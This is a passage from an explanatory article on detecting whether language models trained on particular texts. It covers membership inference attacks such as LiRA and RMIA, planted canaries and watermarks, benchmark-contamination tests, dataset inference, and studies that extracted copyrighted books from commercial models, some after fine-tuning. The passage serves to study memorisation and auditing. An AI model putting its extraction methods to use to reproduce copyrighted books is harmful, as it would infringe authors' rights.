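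They then attacked models trained under realistic conditions, with a single pass over the data and 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for making the best use of computing power.

| Parameters (millions) | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.592 |
| 44 | 0.620 |
| 85 | 0.699 |
| 140 | 0.678 |
| 302 | 0.689 |
| 489 | 0.547 |
| 604 | 0.654 |
| 1,018 | 0.553 |

No model reached 0.7, and the results show no clear trend with model size. Hayes and colleagues suggest that small differences between training runs, or the rule for choosing the amount of data, may explain the drop at 489 million parameters. When they instead trained models of every size on the same 8.3 million texts, larger models were consistently easier to attack. We therefore can't reliably use the table to predict the result for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

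Repetition had a much clearer effect. For the 44-million-parameter model, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it, which is the same amount of training. For a 140-million-parameter model that made repeated passes over about 500,000 texts, the AUC rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two, and membership inference was almost perfect after 13. Removing near-duplicates from C4 made almost no difference to the AUC (0.680 against 0.683), but it removed only about 4% of the texts.

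#### RMIA and InfoRMIA

A tester with fewer reference models may do better with the robust membership inference attack (RMIA). It divides the target model's score for a text, such as its probability, by the reference models' average score, and does the same for a large set of other texts from the same source. The final score is the share of those other texts whose ratio, multiplied by a chosen factor, is no higher than the suspected text's. With a factor of 1, a passage with a ratio of 1.3 scores 0.82 if 8,200 of 10,000 comparison texts have a ratio of 1.3 or less.

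With 4 "in" models, Hayes and colleagues got an AUC of 0.643 from RMIA and 0.594 from LiRA. With 64, they got 0.658 from RMIA and 0.678 from LiRA. RMIA also did better when the tester had only "out" models, at least on the 10-million-parameter model they tried. This is useful in practice because a tester can train "out" models before knowing which texts will need testing. But with 10,000 comparison texts, RMIA's score can take only about 10,000 values, which is too coarse for very low false-positive rates.

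Tao and Shokri's InfoRMIA (2025) recasts RMIA's comparison in terms of information theory. Its token-level version scores each token separately, so it can locate memorisation within a passage. For example, it could pick out a memorised telephone number in an otherwise ordinary paragraph, whereas an average over the paragraph would hide the number.

### Few false accusations, few members found

Hayes and colleagues also tabulate true-positive rates at low false-positive rates for two models trained on only about 500,000 texts, far fewer than is realistic for their size. These models were easier to attack than most of those above, with average AUCs of 0.706 and 0.752. The last two columns below show the precision that the formula gives for the larger model's rates when 1% and 10% of the texts in a collection are members.

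| False-positive rate | Members found, 140M model | Members found, 302M model | Precision, 1% members | Precision, 10% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.4% | 18.1% | 15% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 7.3% | 42% | 89% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 2.7% | 73% | 97% |
| 0.001% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 90% | 99% |

If members are rare, the test can make mostly correct accusations only by missing nearly all of them.

Even these figures assume that the tester can set the threshold exactly. The team knew which texts their target models had not trained on and used them to set the false-positive rate, but an outsider usually lacks such a list. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) took the thresholds from the reference models instead, and assumed that at most 10% of candidates were members. The actual false-positive rates then missed their targets,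 and LiRA's precision often fell from nearly perfect to much lower. The attack also weakened when the target's developer used ordinary methods to prevent overfitting, such as varying the training images or stopping early, and weakened further when the developer started from a model already trained on other data.

The experiments used image classifiers and a model of shopping records, so the size of these effects doesn't carry over to language models. Large language models are usually trained on their data about once and overfit less to begin with, so such methods have less overfitting to remove. The arithmetic of precision does carry over, and so does the difficulty of setting a threshold, which is probably greater for a language model whose training data and procedure are secret.

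### Verdicts on single texts

An average over half a million texts can also hide large changes in the verdicts on individual texts. To measure these changes, Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of the 302-million-parameter model on the same texts, changing only the random seed that sets their order. They attacked every copy with the same 128 reference models. The overall AUC hardly varied between copies, at 0.752 with a standard deviation of 0.007.

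For each text they then calculated a flip rate, the chance that two copies picked at random would lead to opposite verdicts. If a share θ of the copies leads to the verdict "member", then

flip rate = 2 × θ × (1 − θ)

The flip rate is 0 when all the copies agree on a text and about 0.5 when they split evenly. The team called a verdict indistinguishable from a coin flip if 52 to 75 of the 127 copies led to a verdict of "member", because a standard statistical test cannot distinguish counts in that range from those of a fair coin.

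At a false-positive rate of 2%, 18.4% of members had coin-flip verdicts. The share was 39.8% when counting every member with a flip rate of at least 0.4, which means a split of roughly 72 to 28 or closer. Among non-members, the two figures were 0.03% and 0.2%. Non-members are more stable partly because the team reset the threshold for each copy using that copy's non-members. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the team found no clear member of the 302-million-parameter model's training data with a flip rate of 0.2 or lower. The 140-million-parameter model had one, an advertisement for personal trainers. That model's unstable texts included a news item about a tennis player's new coach.

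The problem persisted at a stricter threshold. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% of the true positives for the larger model were coin flips, and 42% had a flip rate of at least 0.4. Jebreel and Sánchez found similar instability in their classifiers. The sets of examples that LiRA flagged at extremely low false-positive rates changed greatly from run to run, although its ranking of all the examples was steadier.

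Hayes and colleagues conclude that a coin-flip verdict, even a correct one, is not reliable evidence about that text, since retraining on the same data would reverse it about half the time. This goes a little too far. If a test flags a certain member in half of all training runs but flags only 2% of non-members, a flag is still considerable evidence of membership, though the absence of a flag means little. Some of the changes in verdict may also reflect real differences in what the model retains, because texts seen late in training tend to be easier to detect and the order may differ between runs. But Hayes and colleagues also expect that a new set of reference models would alter many verdicts, and those changes could be unrelated to what the target model had stored.

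### Detection without extraction

LiRA can detect a member that the model would almost never reproduce. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for the realistically trained 140-million-parameter model. Half the texts in the pool were members, and 713 of these 1,000 were, so even the most confident verdicts were wrong 29% of the time. The researchers then calculated how likely the model was to produce a 50-token passage from each text when given the preceding 50 tokens.

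The highest extraction probability was about 0.0067, or once in 150 attempts, and was for a member. For most of the 1,000 texts, both members and non-members, the probability was below 10⁻⁴³. The team found no correlation between a text's LiRA score and how easily they could extract it.

In the newsletter example, a fall in loss from 3.00 to 2.90 per token makes a 50-token passage about 150 times as probable, which is enough for LiRA to detect. But the probability rises only from about 10⁻⁶⁵ to 10⁻⁶³, so the model will still never write the passage by chance. Conversely, a model may readily produce a common licence notice in which LiRA detects nothing. A positive LiRA result is thus evidence that the text was in the training data and affected the model, but not that the model can reproduce it.

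### Why the test stays in the laboratory

To run LiRA on a commercial model, a tester would need the developer's training recipe, a large supply of data resembling the secret corpus, and enough computing power to train a comparable model 128 times. If models are trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the computation for one training run grows with the square of the model's size, so a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 10,000 times as much as one with a billion. The tester would also need the exact loss on each text, which many commercial services do not provide.

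Using an existing model as the reference takes much less compute, but when Duan and colleagues did this with Pythia, the attack was only slightly better than guessing. One model is not enough to estimate how much the loss varies between training runs, and an outside model may also have been trained on the suspected text.

LiRA is therefore mainly useful for language models as a benchmark for other attacks. Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks could achieve in the same setting, where a fairly small model is trained once on web text. The bound is rough, because LiRA uses only the loss and because some other kinds of text, such as the curated maths in OLMo-Detect, are much easier to detect. With 128 reference models and full knowledge of the training recipe, LiRA reached AUCs between 0.55 and 0.70 on models trained once on ordinary web pages at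 20 tokens per parameter. Some models trained on less data were easier to attack, with AUCs of about 0.75. If a test without reference models gives much higher AUCs for a model trained only once on web pages, the most likely explanation is a difference between the test's members and non-members, such as their dates.

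## Copyright traps in CroissantLLM: planting text to prove training

An outsider cannot run LiRA on a commercial model, and so cannot use it to find out how often a test would wrongly flag a particular article. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that no membership test on ordinary text can supply this number. Their argument has three premises:

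1. To prove to a third party, such as a judge, that a model trained on a text, the accuser must show that the test has a low false-positive rate.
2. The relevant rate is the share of models that the test would flag if the developer had trained them in the same way but without that text.
3. Nobody outside the company can produce such models.

The third premise is hard to dispute for a model such as GPT-4, though the obstacles are access and cost, as with LiRA. If a court ordered the developer to hand over the training data, nobody would need a membership test. The first premise sets a high standard, since courts often weigh evidence that has no known error rate. The argument rules out membership scores as proof, but a suggestive score might still justify a demand for the data.

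### Later text as a substitute

One objection is that the accuser already has texts the model cannot have trained on, because they were published after its training. The accuser could estimate the test's false-positive rate from the share of these texts that the test flags.

Zhang and colleagues reply that this measures how one model treats many texts rather than how many models would treat one text. Suppose that half of all models that never trained on an article have a low loss on it, while every model has a high loss on later articles. The test would flag none of the later articles, so its false-positive rate would appear to be zero, but the rate for the earlier article would be 50%. This extreme example shows that the substitute offers no guarantee, but it doesn't show that the error is usually this large.

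Later texts also differ from earlier ones in date and topic, as WikiMIA showed. A tester can reduce this difference by comparing articles from just before and just after the model's cut-off date. But this comparison doesn't show whether the model was trained on older articles, and if the developer last scraped the site a year before the cut-off, none of the tested articles was in the training data.

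Unpublished drafts avoid the date gap, but publishing a text affects what people write elsewhere on the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose the name "Harry Potter" at random and could equally have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne" in the text of the books.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, showed how a defendant could exploit the difference between a test's average error rate and its error rate on a particular item. For image classifiers, they found or generated images that were outside the training set but closely resembled images a test had flagged. The false-positive rate on these lookalikes was up to several thousand times the rate on the whole dataset.

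### One text chosen at random

The remedy is to prepare the text before publication, so that the tester knows exactly what else might have been published. A planted text of this kind is called a canary. The method has three steps:

1. Define a large set of equally likely texts, such as all nine-digit identifiers.
2. Draw one at random and publish it with the article. Keep the others private.
3. Once the model is available, calculate its loss on the published text and on the others, and rank them.

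If the set is too large to check in full, the tester compares the published text with m unpublished ones drawn at random. If b of those have a loss at least as low, then

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

If the published text has a lower loss than all 999 unpublished ones, b is 0 and p is 1/1,000, or 0.001. If the model never trained on the text, its losses cannot depend on which of the 1,000 texts the publisher drew, so the publisher had a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing the one with the lowest loss. If the published text ranked seventh, p would be 0.007.

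This works even if the model predicts some identifiers, such as 111-111-111, unusually easily, because the publisher was equally likely to draw any identifier. The tester doesn't need to retrain the model, because the probability comes from the draw rather than the training.

A publisher who tests 1,000 separate canaries on a model that trained on none of them should expect about one to rank first, so the p-value is not the probability that the developer is innocent. The calculation is valid only if the alternatives stay secret and nobody quotes or discusses the canary, so a meaningless string is better than a memorable sentence. A judge would probably want a record, made before publication, showing that the draw was random. Even then, the result shows only that the string reached the training data, perhaps through a copy of the article on another site.

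### The CroissantLLM experiment

In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested planted text on a model that memorised little. The term "copyright trap" comes from the fictitious streets that mapmakers drew to catch copyists. The model was CroissantLLM, which has 1.3 billion parameters, and they worked with the team training it on 3 trillion tokens of English, French and code. On books without traps, two existing membership tests had AUCs of only 0.513 and 0.524.

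The researchers put a different trap into each of 7,500 public-domain books. They generated most of the traps with another model, LLaMA-2 7B. Each trap was 25, 50 or 100 tokens long, and they inserted it at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 random places in its book. CroissantLLM was trained on every book twice. For comparison, the researchers generated more sequences in the same way and left them out of the training data, so these non-members did not differ from the traps in date or style.

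The best test divided CroissantLLM's loss on a sequence by LLaMA-2's loss. It had these AUCs:

| Trap length | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only the longest traps with the most copies were clearly detectable, and even for those the test ranked an unused sequence above a real trap in a quarter of pairs. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap also total 100,000 tokens, about the length of the average book in the collection. Less predictable traps were easier to detect, with the AUC for 100-token traps with 1,000 copies rising from about 0.65 for the most predictable to about 0.8 for the least.

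Meeus and colleagues reported AUCs but did not calculate p-values for individual traps. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.748 puts a typical trap about 0.9 standard deviations from the average unused sequence. This gives a p-value of about 0.17, which is too weak to be convincing on its own. But the average score of 20 independent traps would be about 4.2 standard errors from the unused average, so a publisher with many articles could build a strong case from weak traps.

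### Canaries that need fewer copies

Random characters are much less predictable than generated sentences. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, compared a model's loss on a planted random string with its loss on other random strings. To test the method at scale, they used hashes, nearly random strings of digits and letters that programmers post online, many of which were in the training data of the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM. Detection was reliable for hashes that occurred more than about 90 times, and the loss on one 128-character hash that occurred 12 times was 10 standard deviations from the average for random strings. BLOOM is over 100 times the size of CroissantLLM and trained on about a ninth as much text, so the use of random strings is not the only reason detection was easier than in CroissantLLM.

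Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, made canaries harder to filter out by planting invented facts, worded differently across documents. One example was that a dish called Heritage Pie comes from Argentina and contains pheasant. The team compared the model's loss on the planted facts with its loss on 1,000 versions that used other randomly chosen countries and ingredients. For models with 160 million parameters and 100 million tokens of training text, 256 documents were enough for a significant result.

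The documents passed three kinds of duplicate filter, including one designed to remove watermarks. That filter caught both random strings and repeated passages. A tester can also check for the facts by asking the model questions, without needing token probabilities. However, a plausible fact can spread. If a food blog repeats the recipe, the model may learn it there, and a positive result no longer shows that the developer used the owner's documents.

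*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) removed the need for copies. A language model rewrites each document several times, using a different random key each time that makes certain words more likely. The owner publishes one version and keeps the others private. For each document, the tester measures how much better the suspect model predicts the published version than the private versions on average. A t-test then checks whether the average difference across documents is further from zero than chance would explain.

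The team trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on a further 6.7 billion tokens, to which they had added one copy of each of four rewritten benchmarks. All four were detectable, with p-values between 0.0007 and 0.000007. Without the random keys, the p-values were between 0.02 and 0.001. On the original Pythia model, which had not been trained on the rewritten texts, all the p-values were above 0.2. The method gives readers a machine's paraphrase instead of the original text, which may be acceptable for exam questions but hardly for a novel.

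*LexiMark* (2025) makes a smaller change, replacing selected words with less predictable synonyms, and reports better detection than earlier watermarks. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) compares the model's probabilities for canaries with those for matched controls. It finds that planted phrases and code patterns gave a larger advantage than unusual sentence structures, though all the advantages were small. As with any canary, the p-value is guaranteed to be valid only if the planted texts were chosen at random.

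### The published order of a benchmark

Some texts contain a random choice that nobody planted to detect training. For example, if the order of the questions in a benchmark file has no meaning, the published order is one of many equally likely orders. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model gives the published order a higher probability than shuffled ones.

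The simplest version uses the formula for canaries, with shuffled orders in place of unpublished texts. With m shuffles, its p-value cannot fall below 1/(m + 1), so showing that p is below one in a million would take a million shuffles. The team therefore also split the file into about 50 blocks. For each block, they subtracted the average log probability of the shuffled orders from the log probability of the published order. They then used a t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks was above zero.

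Researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets. For test sets with 10 or more copies in the data, the p-values were below one in ten billion. The statistical test detected nothing when the data held a single copy, and it became reliable at about four copies.

The test found little on public models. The clearest result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, a result Oren and colleagues call borderline. The table has 35 such tests, so a value that low would turn up somewhere in it about 3% of the time by chance.

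The main risk is that the questions are in a meaningful order. The team dropped 14 of the 57 files in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, because they led the test to flag GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or a model trained only on biomedical papers. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and flagged every model it tried except one. One benchmark, XQuAD, asks several questions about each paragraph. If the file keeps those questions together, any competent model will predict it better than a shuffled version, so the result may not show contamination. The test can also miss contamination if a developer shuffles the questions before training, because this removes the signal that the test needs.

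### Dataset inference

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, pool weak membership signals from many texts, such as all the passages of a book. The owner supplies suspect texts, which the developer may have used, and validation texts from the same source that were never public. The test then works as follows:

1. Split each group in half. For every text in the first halves, calculate 52 membership scores, including loss, zlib and Min-K%.
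2. Fit a linear model that combines the scores to separate suspect texts from validation texts.
3. Apply it to the second halves, and use a t-test to check whether the suspect texts look more like members.

On Pythia, the test detected training on all 20 parts of the Pile with p-values below 0.1, using about 1,000 texts from each. It gave no false positives when both groups came from the validation data. The way Maini and colleagues combined results partly explains this. They repeated the test on ten random splits and calculated

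p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

Ten p-values of 0.05 would combine to 0.40, so only very strong evidence gets through.

The test needs exact losses and validation texts that match the suspect ones in everything but membership in the training data. The Pile meets the second condition because it was split at random, but most collections do not. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that even small differences in topic and wording between blog posts caused many false positives. It proposes training a generator on the owner's texts and using the generated text for validation. The tester then checks whether adding membership scores helps to separate real from generated text better than the words alone do.

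Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried both versions and a third method in more realistic conditions. Only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. When they used the published test questions as validation texts, ordinary dataset inference wrongly flagged the training questions of MMLU and of DROP, a reading benchmark, on all three OLMo 2 models they tested.

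The synthetic version failed because the generator had too little text. With 2,000 documents per source, its output was so poor that a classifier could tell it from real text with AUCs of about 0.8 to 0.9. On Pythia, only 12 of 32 verdicts were right, fewer than the 16 from always answering "not trained". With a generator trained on nearly all the available text, 23 of the 32 were right.

*Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a test that does not need token probabilities. The tester fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the collection and measures how much its outputs on the rest change. The change tends to be larger for training data. The test works only if the company lets customers fine-tune its model.

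### Limits of planting

A canary has to be in the text before the developer collects it. Adding one to a website today may help an author detect whether future models trained on the page, but not whether existing models did, and a developer with an older copy can keep using it. Planting canaries doesn't help with books and articles already in circulation.

Developers can also remove canaries, deliberately or not. Many delete duplicate documents, which does not affect repeats within a single book, but some also delete repeated passages. When Cui and colleagues applied a filter for repeated runs of 50 tokens, it removed about half the copies of a 100-token watermark but missed random strings of 10 characters. Meeus and colleagues suggested hiding traps in parts of a web page that readers cannot see, and confirmed that a standard web crawler collected one. A developer who extracts only the visible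 text would lose the trap and keep the article, so failing to detect the trap in a model is not evidence that the article was left out of training.

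## The dispute over books recovered from fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek

Most copyrighted books contain no canaries, so testing whether a commercial model has memorised a novel usually requires getting the model to write parts of it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) did this after fine-tuning three models, which means training the finished models further on a fairly small set of examples. They report that the models then reproduced up to 85 to 90% of books that were not among those examples. A critique published in September 2026, whose author helped develop a stricter measure, argues that this percentage is not a valid measure of memorisation.

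### The fine-tuning experiment

The team tested 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. They cut each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each excerpt in about half as many words. They fine-tuned the models to expand summaries into the original passages. To test a book, they gave a fine-tuned model that book's summaries and collected 100 expansions of each.

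For 30 of the books, the fine-tuning examples came from other books by the same author, and the models reproduced 35% of the average book by the team's measure. For the other 51, the examples came only from books by Haruki Murakami, and the average was 49%. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7%. The Murakami result suggests that the models were not just imitating the style of the author under test. The higher average for those 51 books probably reflects the choice of books, which included bestsellers such as *Twilight* and *A Game of Thrones*. Across all 81 books, a book's popularity on Goodreads had a rank correlation of 0.70 with its score.

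Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on copyrighted books, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories worked much less well. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on real books brings out text the models had already stored. Their results for Llama-3.1-405B fit this explanation. The original model scored up to 92%, the version trained to follow instructions scored 10.5–24.5%, and fine-tuning raised that version's scores to 49.7–80.3%.

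### A score built from five-word matches

The team's measure is called book memorisation coverage, or bmc@5. It works like this:

1. Compare every generation with the whole book, and find all runs of five or more consecutive words that occur in both.
2. Remove any words in these runs that belong to a five-word run in the prompt. Discard what remains of a run if it is shorter than five words.
3. Mark the remaining words as covered, and pool the marks from all 100 generations for every excerpt.

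The score is the share of the book's words that have at least one mark:

coverage = words covered at least once / words in the book

Because the score pools matches across generations, it can be high even if no single generation closely resembles the book. If 80 generations each matched a different five-word span of a 400-word excerpt, the excerpt's coverage would be 100%, although no generation shared more than five consecutive words with it.

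The critique's first objection is that five words are too few to rule out coincidence. Suppose a model that has not memorised a five-word phrase would choose each of its words with a probability of 0.3. It would write the phrase in about one attempt in 400, and would have a 22% chance of writing it at least once in 100 attempts. For a 37-word passage, which is about 50 tokens, the length researchers usually require, the probability per attempt would be less than 10⁻¹⁹.

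In 24 of the 243 pairs, coverage was between 20% and 51% although the team counted no match longer than 20 words. The team's counts of long matches may be slightly too low because, according to the critique, its code searches only the excerpt that the prompt summarised and would miss a long passage from elsewhere in the book. The table shows that books with substantial coverage can differ widely in their long matches. Its last two columns count only text from single generations.

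| Book and model | Coverage | Longest match (words) | Matches over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline*, GPT-4o | 91.9% | 394 | 249 |
| *Sapiens*, Gemini | 85.1% | 445 | 1,379 |
| *A Game of Thrones*, DeepSeek | 72.1% | 452 | 1,510 |
| *The Client*, GPT-4o | 47.2% | 20 | 0 |
| *The Love Hypothesis*, GPT-4o | 43.0% | 17 | 0 |
| *On Beauty*, GPT-4o | 25.3% | 19 | 0 |

Another objection in the critique was that the paper did not report how long the matches were. A November 2026 revision of the paper includes these lengths. Matches of five to nine words account for about 90% of the coverage in the same-author experiments and 77% in the Murakami ones. Longer matches therefore cover only about 4% of the average book in the first group and 11% in the second.

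### How a summary can supply the wording

The other main objection is prompt leakage, in which a prompt gives the model some of the wording that the tester then counts as memorised. For example, an unpublished novel might contain the sentence "Marta hid the brass key under the loose stair and said nothing to her brother." The prompt summarises this as "Marta conceals a brass key beneath a loose stair. She does not tell her brother." A model that has never seen the novel could expand the summary into "When the house was quiet, Marta hid the brass key under the loose stair, then went up to bed."

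The novel and the model's sentence share nine consecutive words, from "Marta" to "stair". The longest runs these words share with the summary are "brass key" and "loose stair", so the second step of the calculation removes nothing and all nine words count as memorised. But the model only had to replace "conceals" with "hid" and "beneath" with "under", and change two articles. It could easily make all four changes at least once in 100 attempts.

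The summaries in the experiment were detailed enough for this to happen. The team asked for characters' names and for events in their original order. The average summary contained 57% of the names in its excerpt and 20% of the other significant words. The critique adds that the team's code instructed GPT-4o to use every sentence of the summary in order.

None of this shows how much leakage there was. A nine-word match could come from the summary, memory or both, and the coverage score does not distinguish between these cases.

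### Controls and the revised paper

According to the critique, the paper did not estimate false positives by running the procedure on books published after the models were trained. The paper's comparison used models fine-tuned on machine-written stories, but still tested them on books they had probably trained on. Fine-tuning on good prose might also make a model better at turning a summary into a novelist's wording, which would raise coverage without any memorisation.

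The results of that comparison are also less clear than the paper's description of them as "near-zero extraction". After fine-tuning on machine-written stories, GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* was 19.4%, up from 6.3% before fine-tuning. Its longest match stayed at 18 words, so most of the increase came from short matches. Gemini scored 28.2% and DeepSeek 20.3% in the same test, but they also produced matches of 64 and 90 words. Some of their coverage was therefore memorisation, so these scores aren't a false-positive rate.

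Results for the same book also support the paper's main claim. After fine-tuning on Murakami, GPT-4o's coverage rose to 72.3%, and it produced 551 separate matches of more than 20 words. Better prose would not explain that many long matches.

The revised paper includes two analyses that bear on false positives. For the first, Liu and colleagues paired each of the 30 same-author books with three unrelated books and scored it against text that the fine-tuned models had written from summaries of the unrelated books. Average coverage was 11.1%, compared with 0.9% when they compared the books directly with each other. The difference is presumably in part because 100 generations per excerpt give far more chances for a match.

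The 11.1% figure is a useful estimate of how much coverage common phrases produce, and it is well below the averages of 35% and 49%. But it does not include leakage from the prompt, because a summary of an unrelated novel contains none of the tested book's characters or events and so cannot help the model reconstruct that book's sentences.

The second analysis tested whether models build their matches from words in the summaries in their prompts. If they do, excerpts whose summaries share more words with the original should produce longer matches. The team measured this overlap in four ways and compared it with the longest match for each of 73,170 excerpt–model pairs. All the correlations were between −0.04 and 0.09.

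This is good evidence that the summaries do not explain the longest matches, but the objection was not mainly about those. Leakage would mostly add short matches, and even many short matches may leave an excerpt's longest match unchanged. A more relevant test would compare the overlap with how much coverage comes from matches of five to nine words.

Liu and colleagues also found that the scores across books had a correlation of at least 0.90 between any two of the three models, and that the models tended to cover the same words. The team attributes this to shared training data, which is plausible, especially for the long passages. But the prompts for all three models also contained summaries of the same excerpts, so if short matches came from the prompts, they would tend to be similar across models too.

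Testing the same fine-tuned models on novels published after the models were trained would settle how much of the coverage is false. The new novels should be summarised in the same way and resemble the old books in genre and style. If they scored about 25%, the 25.3% for *On Beauty* would be no evidence of memorisation. If they scored about 11%, leakage would add little to the effect of common phrases, and much more of the coverage would need another explanation.

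### What the long matches establish

Neither objection applies to the longest matches. The longest in a single generation exceeded 460 words, about twice the length of the longest summaries. If a model that had not memorised the passage had a 50% chance of choosing each word correctly, its chance of writing all 460 would be about 10⁻¹³⁸. The team collected roughly seven million generations, which makes no practical difference to odds that small. The critique accepts that a model could not assemble even a 200-word match from a summary.

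The models also often produced passages other than the one they were asked for. Among matches of more than 20 words, 39.9% of GPT-4o's, 21.1% of Gemini's and 14.3% of DeepSeek's came from a different excerpt of the same book. For Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, a model produced text from the same excerpt in response to 23 different prompts. The summary in a prompt is unlikely to supply the wording of a passage it does not describe, so these results are strong evidence of memorisation, even though many of the matches are shorter than the usual 50-token minimum.

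DeepSeek's 1,510 long matches with *A Game of Thrones* do not overlap, so they contain at least 31,000 words of the novel. The GPT-4o results for *The Client* and *The Love Hypothesis* do not show whether the model memorised anything.

Long matches show that a passage was in the training data but not which copy the model learned from. Liu and colleagues took the 50 longest matches for each book and searched for them in two large collections of web text used to train OLMo models. Of the matches longer than 150 words, about 90% were missing from both collections. When the search ignored capital letters and punctuation, only about 13% were missing.

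The team also found that 80 of the 81 books were in Books3 or Library Genesis, two collections of pirated books. They argue that the models probably trained on complete pirated copies, since scattered quotations online would not teach a model hundreds of consecutive words. They may be right, but the looser search found most of the longest passages on the web in some form, and the companies may have gathered web pages that are in neither collection. The evidence that the models memorised the passages is much stronger than the evidence about where they got them.

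### Longer blocks from models without extra fine-tuning

An earlier study, *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), used a stricter measure and did not give the models any summaries. It gave four commercial models a short passage from the start of a book, repeatedly asked them to continue, and then compared all the output with the book.

Their measure, near-verbatim recall, is the share of the book that the output reproduces in long, continuous blocks. A block may contain small differences from the original, but short matches do not count. In the invented example, the nine words about Marta's key would add nothing to the score. These were the results for single runs on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

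| Model | Near-verbatim recall |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The 95.8% for Claude means something different from a coverage of 95.8%. Claude produced nearly the whole novel in long blocks from only a short opening, so the prompts could not have supplied the text. By contrast, a book with high coverage in the fine-tuning experiment may exist only as fragments scattered across thousands of generations, and a reader would need the original to find them and put them in order. By the critique's estimate, generating the text for all 81 books with GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 per book. This weakens the suggestion in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that such output could replace buying a book, but it has no bearing on whether the models memorised the long passages.

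The *Harry Potter* results are not typical. Ahmed and colleagues tested eleven books in copyright, most of them chosen because another model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised them heavily, and most experiments recovered 10% or less of the book. Claude, however, reproduced at least 94% of each of four books, two from this group and two in the public domain.

The scores do not rank the models by how much they memorised, because the team used different settings for each one. GPT-4.1 scored 4.0% because it refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, so its score does not show how much of the remaining chapters it had memorised.

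## Passages removed from the training data that models still completed

Treating a long match as evidence of memorisation assumes that a model cannot complete a long passage it never trained on. Ken Liu, Christopher Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested this assumption in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They took passages that a model could complete, removed them from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete many of the removed passages.

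### Deleting and retraining

The experiment had four steps:

1. Train a model with the GPT-2 architecture on 33.6 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages.
2. Give the model the first 25 tokens of every training document and let it continue, always choosing the most probable token. If the next 25 tokens match the document exactly, put the 50-token passage on a list.
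3. Slide a 50-token window across the training data, and delete the window's contents if they share a run of n tokens with any passage on the list.
4. Train a new model of the same size on the remaining data, and test whether it completes the listed passages.

The team did this with models of four sizes, up to 2.8 billion parameters. In the second step, the smallest model completed 76,648 passages and the largest completed 175,813.

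When n is 50, the filter deletes only exact copies. The new models still completed up to 40% of the listed passages, which would be about 60,000 passages for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. When n was 5, they completed about 1%. These percentages varied little with model size.

The filter misses a copy of a passage if the copy shares no run of n tokens with the original. The middle column below gives the fewest token changes needed for this in a 50-token passage.

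| Run length n | Changes needed to escape | Training data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 99.95% |
| 20 | 2 | 99.4% |
| 10 | 5 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 10 | 69% |

Even the strictest filter misses a copy that differs at every fifth token, although 80% of its tokens are unchanged. The same filter also deletes a lot of unrelated text, because many five-token phrases are common. It removed over 10 billion tokens, compared with about 17 million for exact deletion. The model trained on the remaining text therefore had a much smaller corpus, which may explain part of the drop to 1%.

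In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the exact-deletion test on a larger corpus. They retrained OLMo-2-1B on 210 billion tokens after removing every exact copy of 1,000 passages that an earlier version had completed. The new model still completed 74.4% of them. Many of the passages were software licences and other standard text, such as an advertisement for family records on Ancestry. Such text exists in many slightly different versions, which probably explains why the share was higher than the 40% in the earlier test.

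### What the survivors were

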